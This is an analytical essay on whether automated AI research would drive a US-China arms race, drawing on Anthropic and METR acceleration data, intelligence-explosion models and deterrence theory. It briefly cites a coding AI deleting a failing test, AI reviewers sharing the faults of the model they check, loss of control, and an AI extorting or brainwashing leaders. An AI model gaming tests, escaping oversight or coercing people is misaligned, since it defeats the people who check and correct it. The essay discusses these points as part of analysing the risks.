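# The US-China arms race as a driver of AI development when AI research is rapidly automated

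## Automated AI research and the US-China starting position

The United States and China develop the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some analysts argue that automating AI research would push the two countries into an arms race. In their view, progress would accelerate as AI systems took over the work of improving AI, and a lead of a few months would give a country far more power than it would have before. Each government would therefore fear the other's lead, and both would speed up and conceal their own programmes.

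Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a version of this danger in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, though they judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Several of the steps leading to this danger might not happen. AI might do most of the research without speeding it up much, because experiments have to wait for computer chips. A government that fears its rival's lead might also seek an agreement instead of speeding up its own programme.

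### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. One such system could draft contracts as well as a leading lawyer and debug software as well as a leading engineer. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

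An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability from AI improving AI. For example, one generation of systems might take a year to build its successor, the next six months and the one after that three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses the term more strictly, only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which AI keeps speeding up AI progress even if the supply of human researchers and chips stops growing.

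Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less computing, and the progress multiplier is how many times faster it runs with AI help than without. At a multiplier of three, a laboratory makes as much algorithmic progress in four months as its staff alone would make in a year. A lead of six calendar months at that multiplier therefore equals eighteen months of progress at the ordinary human pace.

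A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state that could disable every other country's nuclear forces before they could fire would have one. An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side speeds up because it fears the other's gains, as when two navies order ships in response to each other's orders. Many such races arise from a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. For example, a country that builds missile defences to protect itself can appear to its neighbour to be preparing to attack without fear of reprisal.

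Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, so a theft can quickly erase a lead. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A coding system that deletes a failing test when its developers wanted it to fix the program is misaligned in a small way. Much of the worry about a race is that it would leave less time to align far more powerful systems.

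### How far automation has got

Most of the detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it counts lines and ignores quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks the real number was somewhat lower.

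So far, people still mostly choose what to work on. To test models' judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the human had chosen badly, the result shows a trend among models but doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers in general.

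In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader index. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, it uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervised. More than 90% of the work was rated as close collaboration or higher, and none as fully autonomous. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and that Claude models then investigated how staff did each task and rated Claude's involvement.

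OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published figures on how much it uses AI in research, but these measure results even less directly. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from an OpenAI report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues cite another OpenAI figure, a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of research computing that went to internal coding agents. These increases show that researchers find the agents worth the expense, but not how much the agents speed up research.

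Self-reports can also overstate how much AI tools help. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers and separated gains in speed from gains in value. People with AI tools take on extra tasks that the tools do quickly but that were not worth doing before, so their reported speed rises more than the value of their output.

The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that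 Anthropic's own composite of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

On the simplest reading, those numbers imply that AI had a smaller effect than the headline figure. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them around twelve times as productive, even though models were improving only twice as fast.

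METR's estimate is also less certain than its interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary, other analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports two more of METR's cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may make the models look better than they are, and progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. The public cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).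 He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap to go faster.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's chips and staff could keep growing while better tools gave its researchers a single large boost. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress would go on accelerating if such inputs stopped growing, and reduced the question to a product of three quantities:

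return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each term is roughly the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the product of the terms is greater than one, each round of improvement is larger than the last, but if it is less than one, the rounds shrink and improvement gradually stops.

The economists set the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one extra point on the index, the distance between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual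 value, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% a point, which is below the threshold even with a fourfold figure that they think is too high.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first term. Tripling is an estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and the same paper lists a newer estimate under which algorithmic efficiency across the whole process grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research inputs, which OpenAI's hundredfold figure may point to, would raise the threshold again. In a separate note on the paper for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid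 acceleration.

Not every acceleration in AI progress comes from automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The gains from a single new technique like this can run out.

### Where the two countries stand

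These measurements all come from American companies, although Chinese laboratories also work on self-improving AI. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI compared finished models directly using the Arena ratings (Stanford HAI, 2026). People vote between the answers of competing models, and a formula like the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503, and xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of it. Alibaba, the highest-rated Chinese company on the list, had 1,449 and DeepSeek had 1,424.

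Under the Elo formula used in chess, a 54-point deficit means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. They would prefer it to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. An ordinary user might barely notice such a gap.

The gap between the best closed and open models is a second, less direct indicator of China's position. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. Stanford HAI put the best closed model's lead over the best open one at 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. That gap widened even as the four American leaders moved closer to one another in performance.

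The other part of the starting position is computing power, and American companies have more of it than Chinese companies. Automated research makes computing power more important because the same chips must train models, run experiments and run the AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, with similar proportions at Chinese companies. World AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a country one year behind at that rate has only about 30% of the leader's capacity and can run far fewer experiments.

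Laboratories may also gain more from a new method when they work at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and 1.5 times a year at small scale. If that pattern holds, a Chinese laboratory that learned an American method would gain less from it than an American laboratory would until it had comparable chips.

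A wide gap in chips can therefore coexist with a narrow gap in votes. Voters reward pleasant answers to everyday questions, on which strong models differ little, so votes are a weaker measure of performance on the long technical tasks that matter for research. They also cover only models that the public can use. METR's assessment of Anthropic describes three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026, and public rankings of that period could not include them. Measuring the lag in months can also hide a growing difference in capability. If the leader's pace doubles, a follower that stays six months behind is behind by what used to be a year of progress.

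### Evidence about an event that has not happened

No state has yet had an intelligence explosion, so all evidence about how rivals would behave in one is indirect. Strategic argument can show that fear and haste follow from certain premises about power, but not that leaders in Washington or Beijing accept those premises. Formal models make the premises explicit and show which ones the result depends on. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. Halperin also co-wrote the paper that finds today's feedback loops too weak for explosive growth, but that paper leaves open whether the automation assumed in the simulation will arrive.

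A written scenario such as AI 2027, which describes a race to superintelligence month by month, can test whether the steps fit together in time, though a coherent scenario may still be unlikely. Wargames show which choices people find natural under simulated pressure, although their mistakes have no real consequences. Past arms races show what governments decided when the stakes were real, but those decisions were about weapons that could not improve themselves.

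The most direct evidence of how the United States and China would respond to much faster AI progress is what their governments and companies have recently spent, restricted, stolen, published and negotiated. But the pace of progress at the most closely examined laboratory has roughly doubled over this period, which may be too small a change to show what either state would do if progress were ten times as fast.

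## Why a rapid intelligence explosion raises the stakes of being ahead

Strategists who expect an arms race argue that once AI does the research, each advance speeds up the next, and the country in the lead benefits from this first. It can then turn better AI into military, cyber and economic power. Its rival cannot see how large the lead is or trust the leader not to use it, so the rival has to respond before the gap opens.

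The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that if the transition to superintelligence were fast enough, the first project would probably finish it before any other had begun, which would give that project a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite him as one of several writers who think that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world.

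### How a small lead grows

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. This growth makes little difference while AI does a small share of research, but once AI does about as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate. They conclude that a century of technological progress will probably fit into less than a decade.

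In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's existing computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. Each improvement the AI researchers made would also enlarge or improve the workforce that made the next one.

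The more AI research speeds up, the more progress a lead of a few months represents. Suppose two projects are six calendar months apart, and each speeds up tenfold when its AI reaches the same threshold. The leader makes 60 months of ordinary progress in the six months before the follower reaches the threshold. From then on both run at the same speed, so the follower stays six calendar months and 60 months of ordinary progress behind. If the speedup were only 1.5 times, the leader would be nine months of ordinary progress ahead.

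If algorithmic efficiency ordinarily triples each year, a follower sixty months behind needs about 240 times as much computing as the leader to get the same result. A follower nine months behind needs a little over twice as much.

Both sides therefore have a reason to hurry. If the follower cut its lag from six calendar months to five, it would shrink the eventual gap by ten months of progress at a multiplier of ten, but by only a month and a half at 1.5. A one-month delay by the leader would shrink the gap by the same amount.

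The example exaggerates how suddenly the gap would open, because it assumes the multiplier jumps to ten at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that, on central estimates and with no other bottlenecks, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. If it rose steadily over 18 months, the leader would be only 15 months of progress ahead when the follower crossed the threshold. The gap would not reach 60 months until two years after the leader crossed it, so the follower would have much longer to notice and respond.

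### Diminishing returns

Progress might not compound for long. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which is one of the objections that the philosopher David Thorstad raises in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how both effects enter a standard economic model. If A is the efficiency of AI researchers and the amount of computing stays fixed, then:

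speed of improvement in A = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. When λ is larger than β, doubling A more than doubles the speed of improvement, so percentage growth speeds up. With λ at 0.6, for example, each doubling of A multiplies the speed by about 2.3 if β is 0.4, but by only about 1.7 if β is 0.8, in which case percentage growth slows down.

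Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's estimates of this balance, which are based on historical data. The measure is the return to research effort, and progress accelerates when it is above 1. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they come from limited data and apply to a future in which AI does all of the research. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues that fell below the threshold was for today's partly automated research, so both results can be right.

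Other bottlenecks could still slow the process. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues also say that if experiments have to grow in step with those runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion, though they consider the evidence on whether experiments must grow this way mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that better efficiency supplies more automated researchers, but that if some essential tasks still need people, growth slows as those people become the limiting factor.

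Ord's main objection to the most extreme forecasts is that each round of improvement takes some minimum time, because a model has to be trained or a chip manufactured. He describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord doubts that real cycles could keep getting shorter like this. He thinks growth could plausibly settle at a high but steady percentage rate and later level off.

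Most of the strategic argument survives this objection, because it doesn't require growth to become infinite. A steady multiplier of ten for six months is enough to produce a 60-month lead. Ord himself warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### A large but brief advantage

A ceiling on capability weakens the argument more. If AI cannot improve beyond 60 months of ordinary progress past the threshold, the leader reaches the ceiling at month 6, just as the follower crosses the threshold. The follower then gains ten months of ordinary progress every calendar month and catches up at month 12. The table shows the gap in months of ordinary progress.

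| Months after the leader crosses the threshold | Multiplier of 1.5 | Multiplier of 10 | Multiplier of 10 with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 33 | 33 |
| 6 | 9 | 60 | 60 |
| 9 | 9 | 60 | 30 |
| 12 | 9 | 60 | 0 |

Nobody knows where a real ceiling would be. Ord mentions limits in the training data, silicon chips, neural networks as a method, and the AI that starts the process. With a ceiling ten times higher, at 600 months, the gap would stay at its full 60 months for four and a half years. The two countries might also hit different ceilings. If American companies could go further because they had more computing power, some of the gap would remain after Chinese progress had stopped.

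With the lower ceiling, the gap stays above half its peak for just over six months. In that time the leading state would have to recognise how far ahead it was, decide what to do, and develop and deploy weapons or cyber tools that used its advantage. It would then have to use them, or threaten to, before the follower caught up. The Manhattan Project took about three years to build an atomic bomb, despite wartime urgency.

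AI might speed up the technical part of such an effort, but it would help the people in charge less. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century's events at ten times their real speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. A government with a six-month window might therefore waste its lead or use it recklessly.

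Even if a state used its lead successfully, its advantage might not last. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that military competition in AI has no finish line comparable to the first Moon landing. To win permanently, a state would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it afterwards, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force lasting submission. They think politicians who speak of winning the race should say openly whether they mean this.

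A government could value a temporary lead for smaller reasons, such as better intelligence gathering or a stronger position in negotiations. Those gains would justify competition, as they do in other technologies, but not treating second place as a threat to national survival.

### How quickly a rival can copy

The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks too easily for this assumption to hold. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and disclosed little about its methods, but competitors could still see that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

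If the follower could always copy the leader's advances within four months, the lead would shrink but not disappear. The follower would never be more than four calendar months behind, but at a multiplier of ten, four months equals 40 months of ordinary progress. To keep the gap to nine months of ordinary progress, the follower would have to copy each advance in less than a month.

The time a follower needs to catch up might also change during an intelligence explosion. DeepSeek had the released o1 as evidence of what was possible, but a company could keep its best automated researchers for internal use, which might lengthen the delay. Espionage could shorten it, because stealing a method could be much faster than rediscovering it, and stolen model weights would immediately give the follower the leader's AI researchers. A follower with fewer chips would still run fewer copies of them.

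Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leader's advantage lies in factories, capital and practical skill. They consider AI software different because it spreads through papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers. AI computing power, however, depends on chip factories, so a lead in hardware could last much longer than a lead in algorithms.

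Arbel and Tokson accept that recursive self-improvement could produce a lasting lead if its returns were exponential. But they doubt the returns would be exponential, and they expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems begin to improve themselves. The worked example assumes exponential returns because ordinary progress already cuts computing needs by a constant factor every year. Under that assumption, a follower that starts self-improvement late improves as fast as the leader but never catches up, unless it copies the leader or the leader hits a ceiling.

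### From better AI to military power

A large lead in AI research is dangerous to a rival only if the leader can turn it into power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case that it could become military power in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. That would be like an army going from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

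Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had prepared its defences, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. But the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

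The Gulf War comparison is better evidence that a lead of years would be decisive than that a lead of months would be. If a century of military progress took a decade, a 20- to 30-year advantage would require a calendar lead of two to three years. A six-month lead would amount to about five years of military progress. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, and the first superhuman systems might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking. The Gulf War provides no evidence about whether such an attack would work.

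The coalition had also spent many years building its weapons and training people to use them. James Fearon, a political scientist, stresses this gap between designing a weapon and being able to use it in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, supply chains and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, and the armed forces then have to learn to fight with the swarm. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains would go to the country that used AI to make its defence industry more efficient, and that doing so depends on politics and organisation as much as on intelligence.

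Cyber weapons would face fewer of these delays, because a state can copy software without building a factory. Chan and colleagues use cyberspace as their example of a field where an intelligence explosion could make a modest military lead decisive. They also note that both attack and defence in cyberspace could move at the speed of AI. The result would depend on whether the follower's defences improved quickly enough, and a follower 60 months behind would have much weaker AI for defence.

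Aschenbrenner also expects the leader to gain an economic advantage. He thinks that if robots took over physical work, growth could reach tens of percent a year and the leader could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would bring lasting control of the AI market, because users switch easily between models and many care as much about cost and reliability as about capability. This evidence comes from today's chatbots, so it is only weak evidence about an economy of automated factories.

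### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. If its government could still destroy American cities after a defeat on the battlefield, it would have a way to resist conquest. Aschenbrenner therefore has to show that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence too. He suggests that better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

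Fearon thinks that neither a disarming first strike nor a near-perfect missile defence is likely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment, without ever having rehearsed the whole operation in realistic conditions. Thousands of steps would have to go right. Even if a strike depended on only 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%.

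Without any advanced AI of its own, the defender could make the attacker's job harder by deploying decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or hiding weapons in places that missile defences do not cover. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose small nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, an enormous economic lead would not allow the United States to conquer China.

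This is the strongest objection to the claim that a lead of months would be decisive. The follower's nuclear forces already exist, whereas the leader would have to invent, build and trust an untested means of defeating them before its lead ran out. The follower might still have to improve its forces quickly, which Fearon accepts could be costly and dangerous.

Fearon's confidence depends on limits to what superintelligence could do. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could extort or brainwash a country's leaders, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the worst problems in that case. He also doubts the value of defining capabilities that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. Nobody before modern medicine could have imagined a virus, but biological warfare later became a real risk.

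Nuclear deterrence would also leave countries much to compete over. Fearon allows that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might seize or hold territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to defend. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead could matter a great deal in such a conflict even if it did not give the leading country dominance over all rivals.

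### Why fear of a future imbalance can cause conflict now

AI makes it difficult for a rival to measure the lead or trust the leader's intentions, which gives the rival more reason to worry. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capability is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise and often wrong. The two governments could therefore disagree about who was stronger. A secret cyberattack might also have weakened one side without its knowledge.

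Companies use their best systems internally before they release them, so a large share of AI research could be automated before outsiders noticed. A foreign government can use sales records and satellite images of data centres to estimate how many advanced chips a country has. But it could learn little from that estimate about a tenfold gain that came from better algorithms on the same chips.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. She suggests that a faster and more open race could make conflict less likely by shortening the period in which states have to guess. Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal works only if competitors are open with each other, and a tight race would give them strong reasons to be secretive.

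Even perfect information would not solve the problem of trust. Scholars of international relations have long regarded shifts in power as a cause of war, because a state in relative decline may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains that the two states cannot always avoid war by bargaining, because they face a commitment problem. The rising state might promise to treat the declining one generously, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger.

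Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 units a year for ten years. They are equally strong this year, but from next year one of them, the rising state, would win a war nine times out of ten. Each side loses 50 units in a war, and the winner keeps the territory. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 1,000 units, minus the 50 lost in the war, which comes to 450. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole territory this year, worth 100. From next year the declining state could expect only 40 from fighting, so it couldn't demand more than that, and waiting is worth at most 140 in total.

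Both states would do better to split the territory peacefully for all ten years, which would give each of them 500. But the declining state cannot rely on the rising state to keep to that split, because the rising state could take nearly everything a year later. The declining state may therefore choose war even though its rival has done nothing hostile and sincerely wants peace.

An intelligence explosion could shift power much faster than ordinary economic growth does. In the worked example, the leader's advantage grows from six months of progress when it crosses the threshold to 60 months half a year later. A follower that expected this would have to act while its position was still strong. It could speed up its own programme, steal the leader's work, seek an agreement or, in the extreme case, attack. The leader would know this and have its own reasons to hurry and to hide its progress.

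By the same reasoning, Aschenbrenner thinks an arms control agreement would be very unstable near superintelligence, because a state that broke it could gain a decisive advantage before the other side responded. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help states monitor agreements and might even enable them to make binding commitments, which would remove the cause of this instability. However, governments would need these tools before the shift in power began.

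Rendall and colleagues also give several reasons to doubt that fear of a power shift would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. An attack might not stop a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. But leaders have accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a dangerous shift in power, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be more likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

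Speeding up AI development is cheaper and safer than fighting, so a frightened government would probably try it first. The commitment problem is therefore a stronger reason to expect an arms race than a war.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

Diminishing returns, copying and nuclear deterrence all make a decisive advantage less likely, but they would prevent a race only if leaders believed this. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. A state might take preventive action because it feared a disarming first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

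A government might spend a great deal to avoid coming second even if it saw only a one-in-ten chance that a lead would be decisive, much as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. Its rival would see the extra spending but not how unsure the government was.

Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can start one by setting off a security dilemma. Each new round of investment then gives both sides more evidence that the race is real. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might feel compelled to start racing if the American account of a race takes hold.

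## How rivalry becomes pressure for speed and secrecy

Fear of a rival's lead affects AI developers' decisions, such as how long to test a model, what to use their chips for and whom to tell about a discovery. When research is automated, developers lose more ground to rivals by making the cautious choice in each case.

### What a month of caution costs

Suppose the leader of the same two projects, six calendar months apart, stops work for one month to test its AI after it has reached the threshold. At a multiplier of ten, the leader loses ten months of ordinary progress, and the eventual gap shrinks from 60 months to 50. In calendar time, it loses one month and stays five months ahead.

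The pause uses up one sixth of the lead whether officials count in calendar months or in months of progress, but the choice of unit may change their decision. An official who thinks in calendar months sees a comfortable lead and may approve the pause, while one who thinks in months of progress sees the country losing most of a year's work and may refuse. Comparing the length of the pause with the lead is more useful. A leader only one month ahead would lose its whole lead by stopping for a month, however much automation speeds up research.

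The benefit of the pause depends on how much AI systems speed up safety work. If they speed it up tenfold, as they do AI development, a month's pause allows as much safety research as ten months at the ordinary pace. If the work has to wait for human judgement, the pause allows only one month's worth, though the leader still gives up ten months' worth of AI development.

Rendall and colleagues argue that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so the least careful competitor has an advantage. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

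### Why rivalry weakens regulation

Laws that require testing or approval also slow development, so opponents can argue that regulation helps the rival. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that developing AI a month sooner does more for national security than any risk reduction from oversight. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban, which never became law, warned that the United States would otherwise lose an AI arms race to China.

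Abiri thinks the argument for racing without safeguards depends on three false assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that such a race makes a country safer. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. He says that if both countries remove their safeguards, both will become more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

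Abiri's evidence on leads and innovation is weaker for an intelligence explosion than for ordinary competition. The gap between the two countries closed before AI did much of the research, when a lag of a few months represented far less progress than it would if AI sped up progress tenfold. Much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation concerns environmental rules, which companies can adapt to over years. It provides little evidence of how much progress a one-month approval process would delay when AI does the research. Abiri's point about shared danger doesn't have this problem, because faster progress would leave both countries less time to build defences.

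Many safety rules would slow the United States far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. That estimate doesn't cover a long pause by the United States alone, and most people who want a pause want both countries to join it.

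### Chips, human checks and state support

A laboratory also has to divide its chips between serving customers, which brings in money, and running AI researchers, which speeds up the next model. Suppose a company splits its chips evenly between the two. By withdrawing its public products, it could double its number of AI researchers, and its research might go 50% faster even if the extra researchers were less useful than the first ones. A company that feared a decisive defeat would find this tempting. It might sell an older, cheaper model to the public and keep most of its chips for internal work.

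Safety researchers need the same chips as researchers working on capabilities. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect fierce competition to push most human and AI labour towards increasing capabilities and defending against rivals, leaving less for safety.

Human checks become harder to defend as the work around them speeds up. A laboratory might need 26 weeks to develop each new model and then two weeks for people to review it before the next one begins. If AI makes development ten times as fast but review still takes two weeks, the cycle shrinks from 28 weeks to 4.6, and review's share of it rises from 7% to 43%. The laboratory then works about six times as fast as before, but without the review it would work almost eleven times as fast.

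The laboratory could give the review to AI systems. This would save most of the time the review takes, but the AI reviewers might share the faults of the model they were checking. People could check a sample of the reviewers' work, although a serious fault might not appear in the sample.

Governments can remove limits that companies cannot remove alone. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that electricity supply will limit the largest data centres more than chip supply will. He expects a trillion-dollar cluster to need about 100 gigawatts, and points out that in a decade China built roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American projects can spend years waiting for permits. A government that believed national survival was at stake could shorten that wait, reserve chips for its laboratories and sign contracts that replaced their income from products.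 The laboratories would then have less need to release products, and a government that had paid for speed might be reluctant to let them slow down.

### Why secrecy becomes more valuable

Unlike a chatbot, an automated AI researcher could do the work of building the next model for whoever stole it. Aschenbrenner warns that China could use a stolen system to start its own intelligence explosion, and could overtake the United States if it was willing to be less careful.

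In the six-month example, if the follower stole the leader's model three months after the leader crossed the threshold, it would gain a model 33 months of ordinary progress ahead of its own. If the multiplier were only 1.5, the stolen model would be 7.5 months ahead. The follower therefore gains more than four times as much progress from the theft at the higher multiplier, not counting any research the stolen model later does.

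Labs need to protect the valuable methods their staff know as well as the model weights. Aschenbrenner thinks a one-hour call would be enough to explain the main ingredients of a leading model, such as its design and the rules for scaling it up. He doubts that Chinese companies would lack the practical experience to use this information, because they already know how to run large training projects. A lab that accepted this argument would tell fewer of its staff how its best models work.

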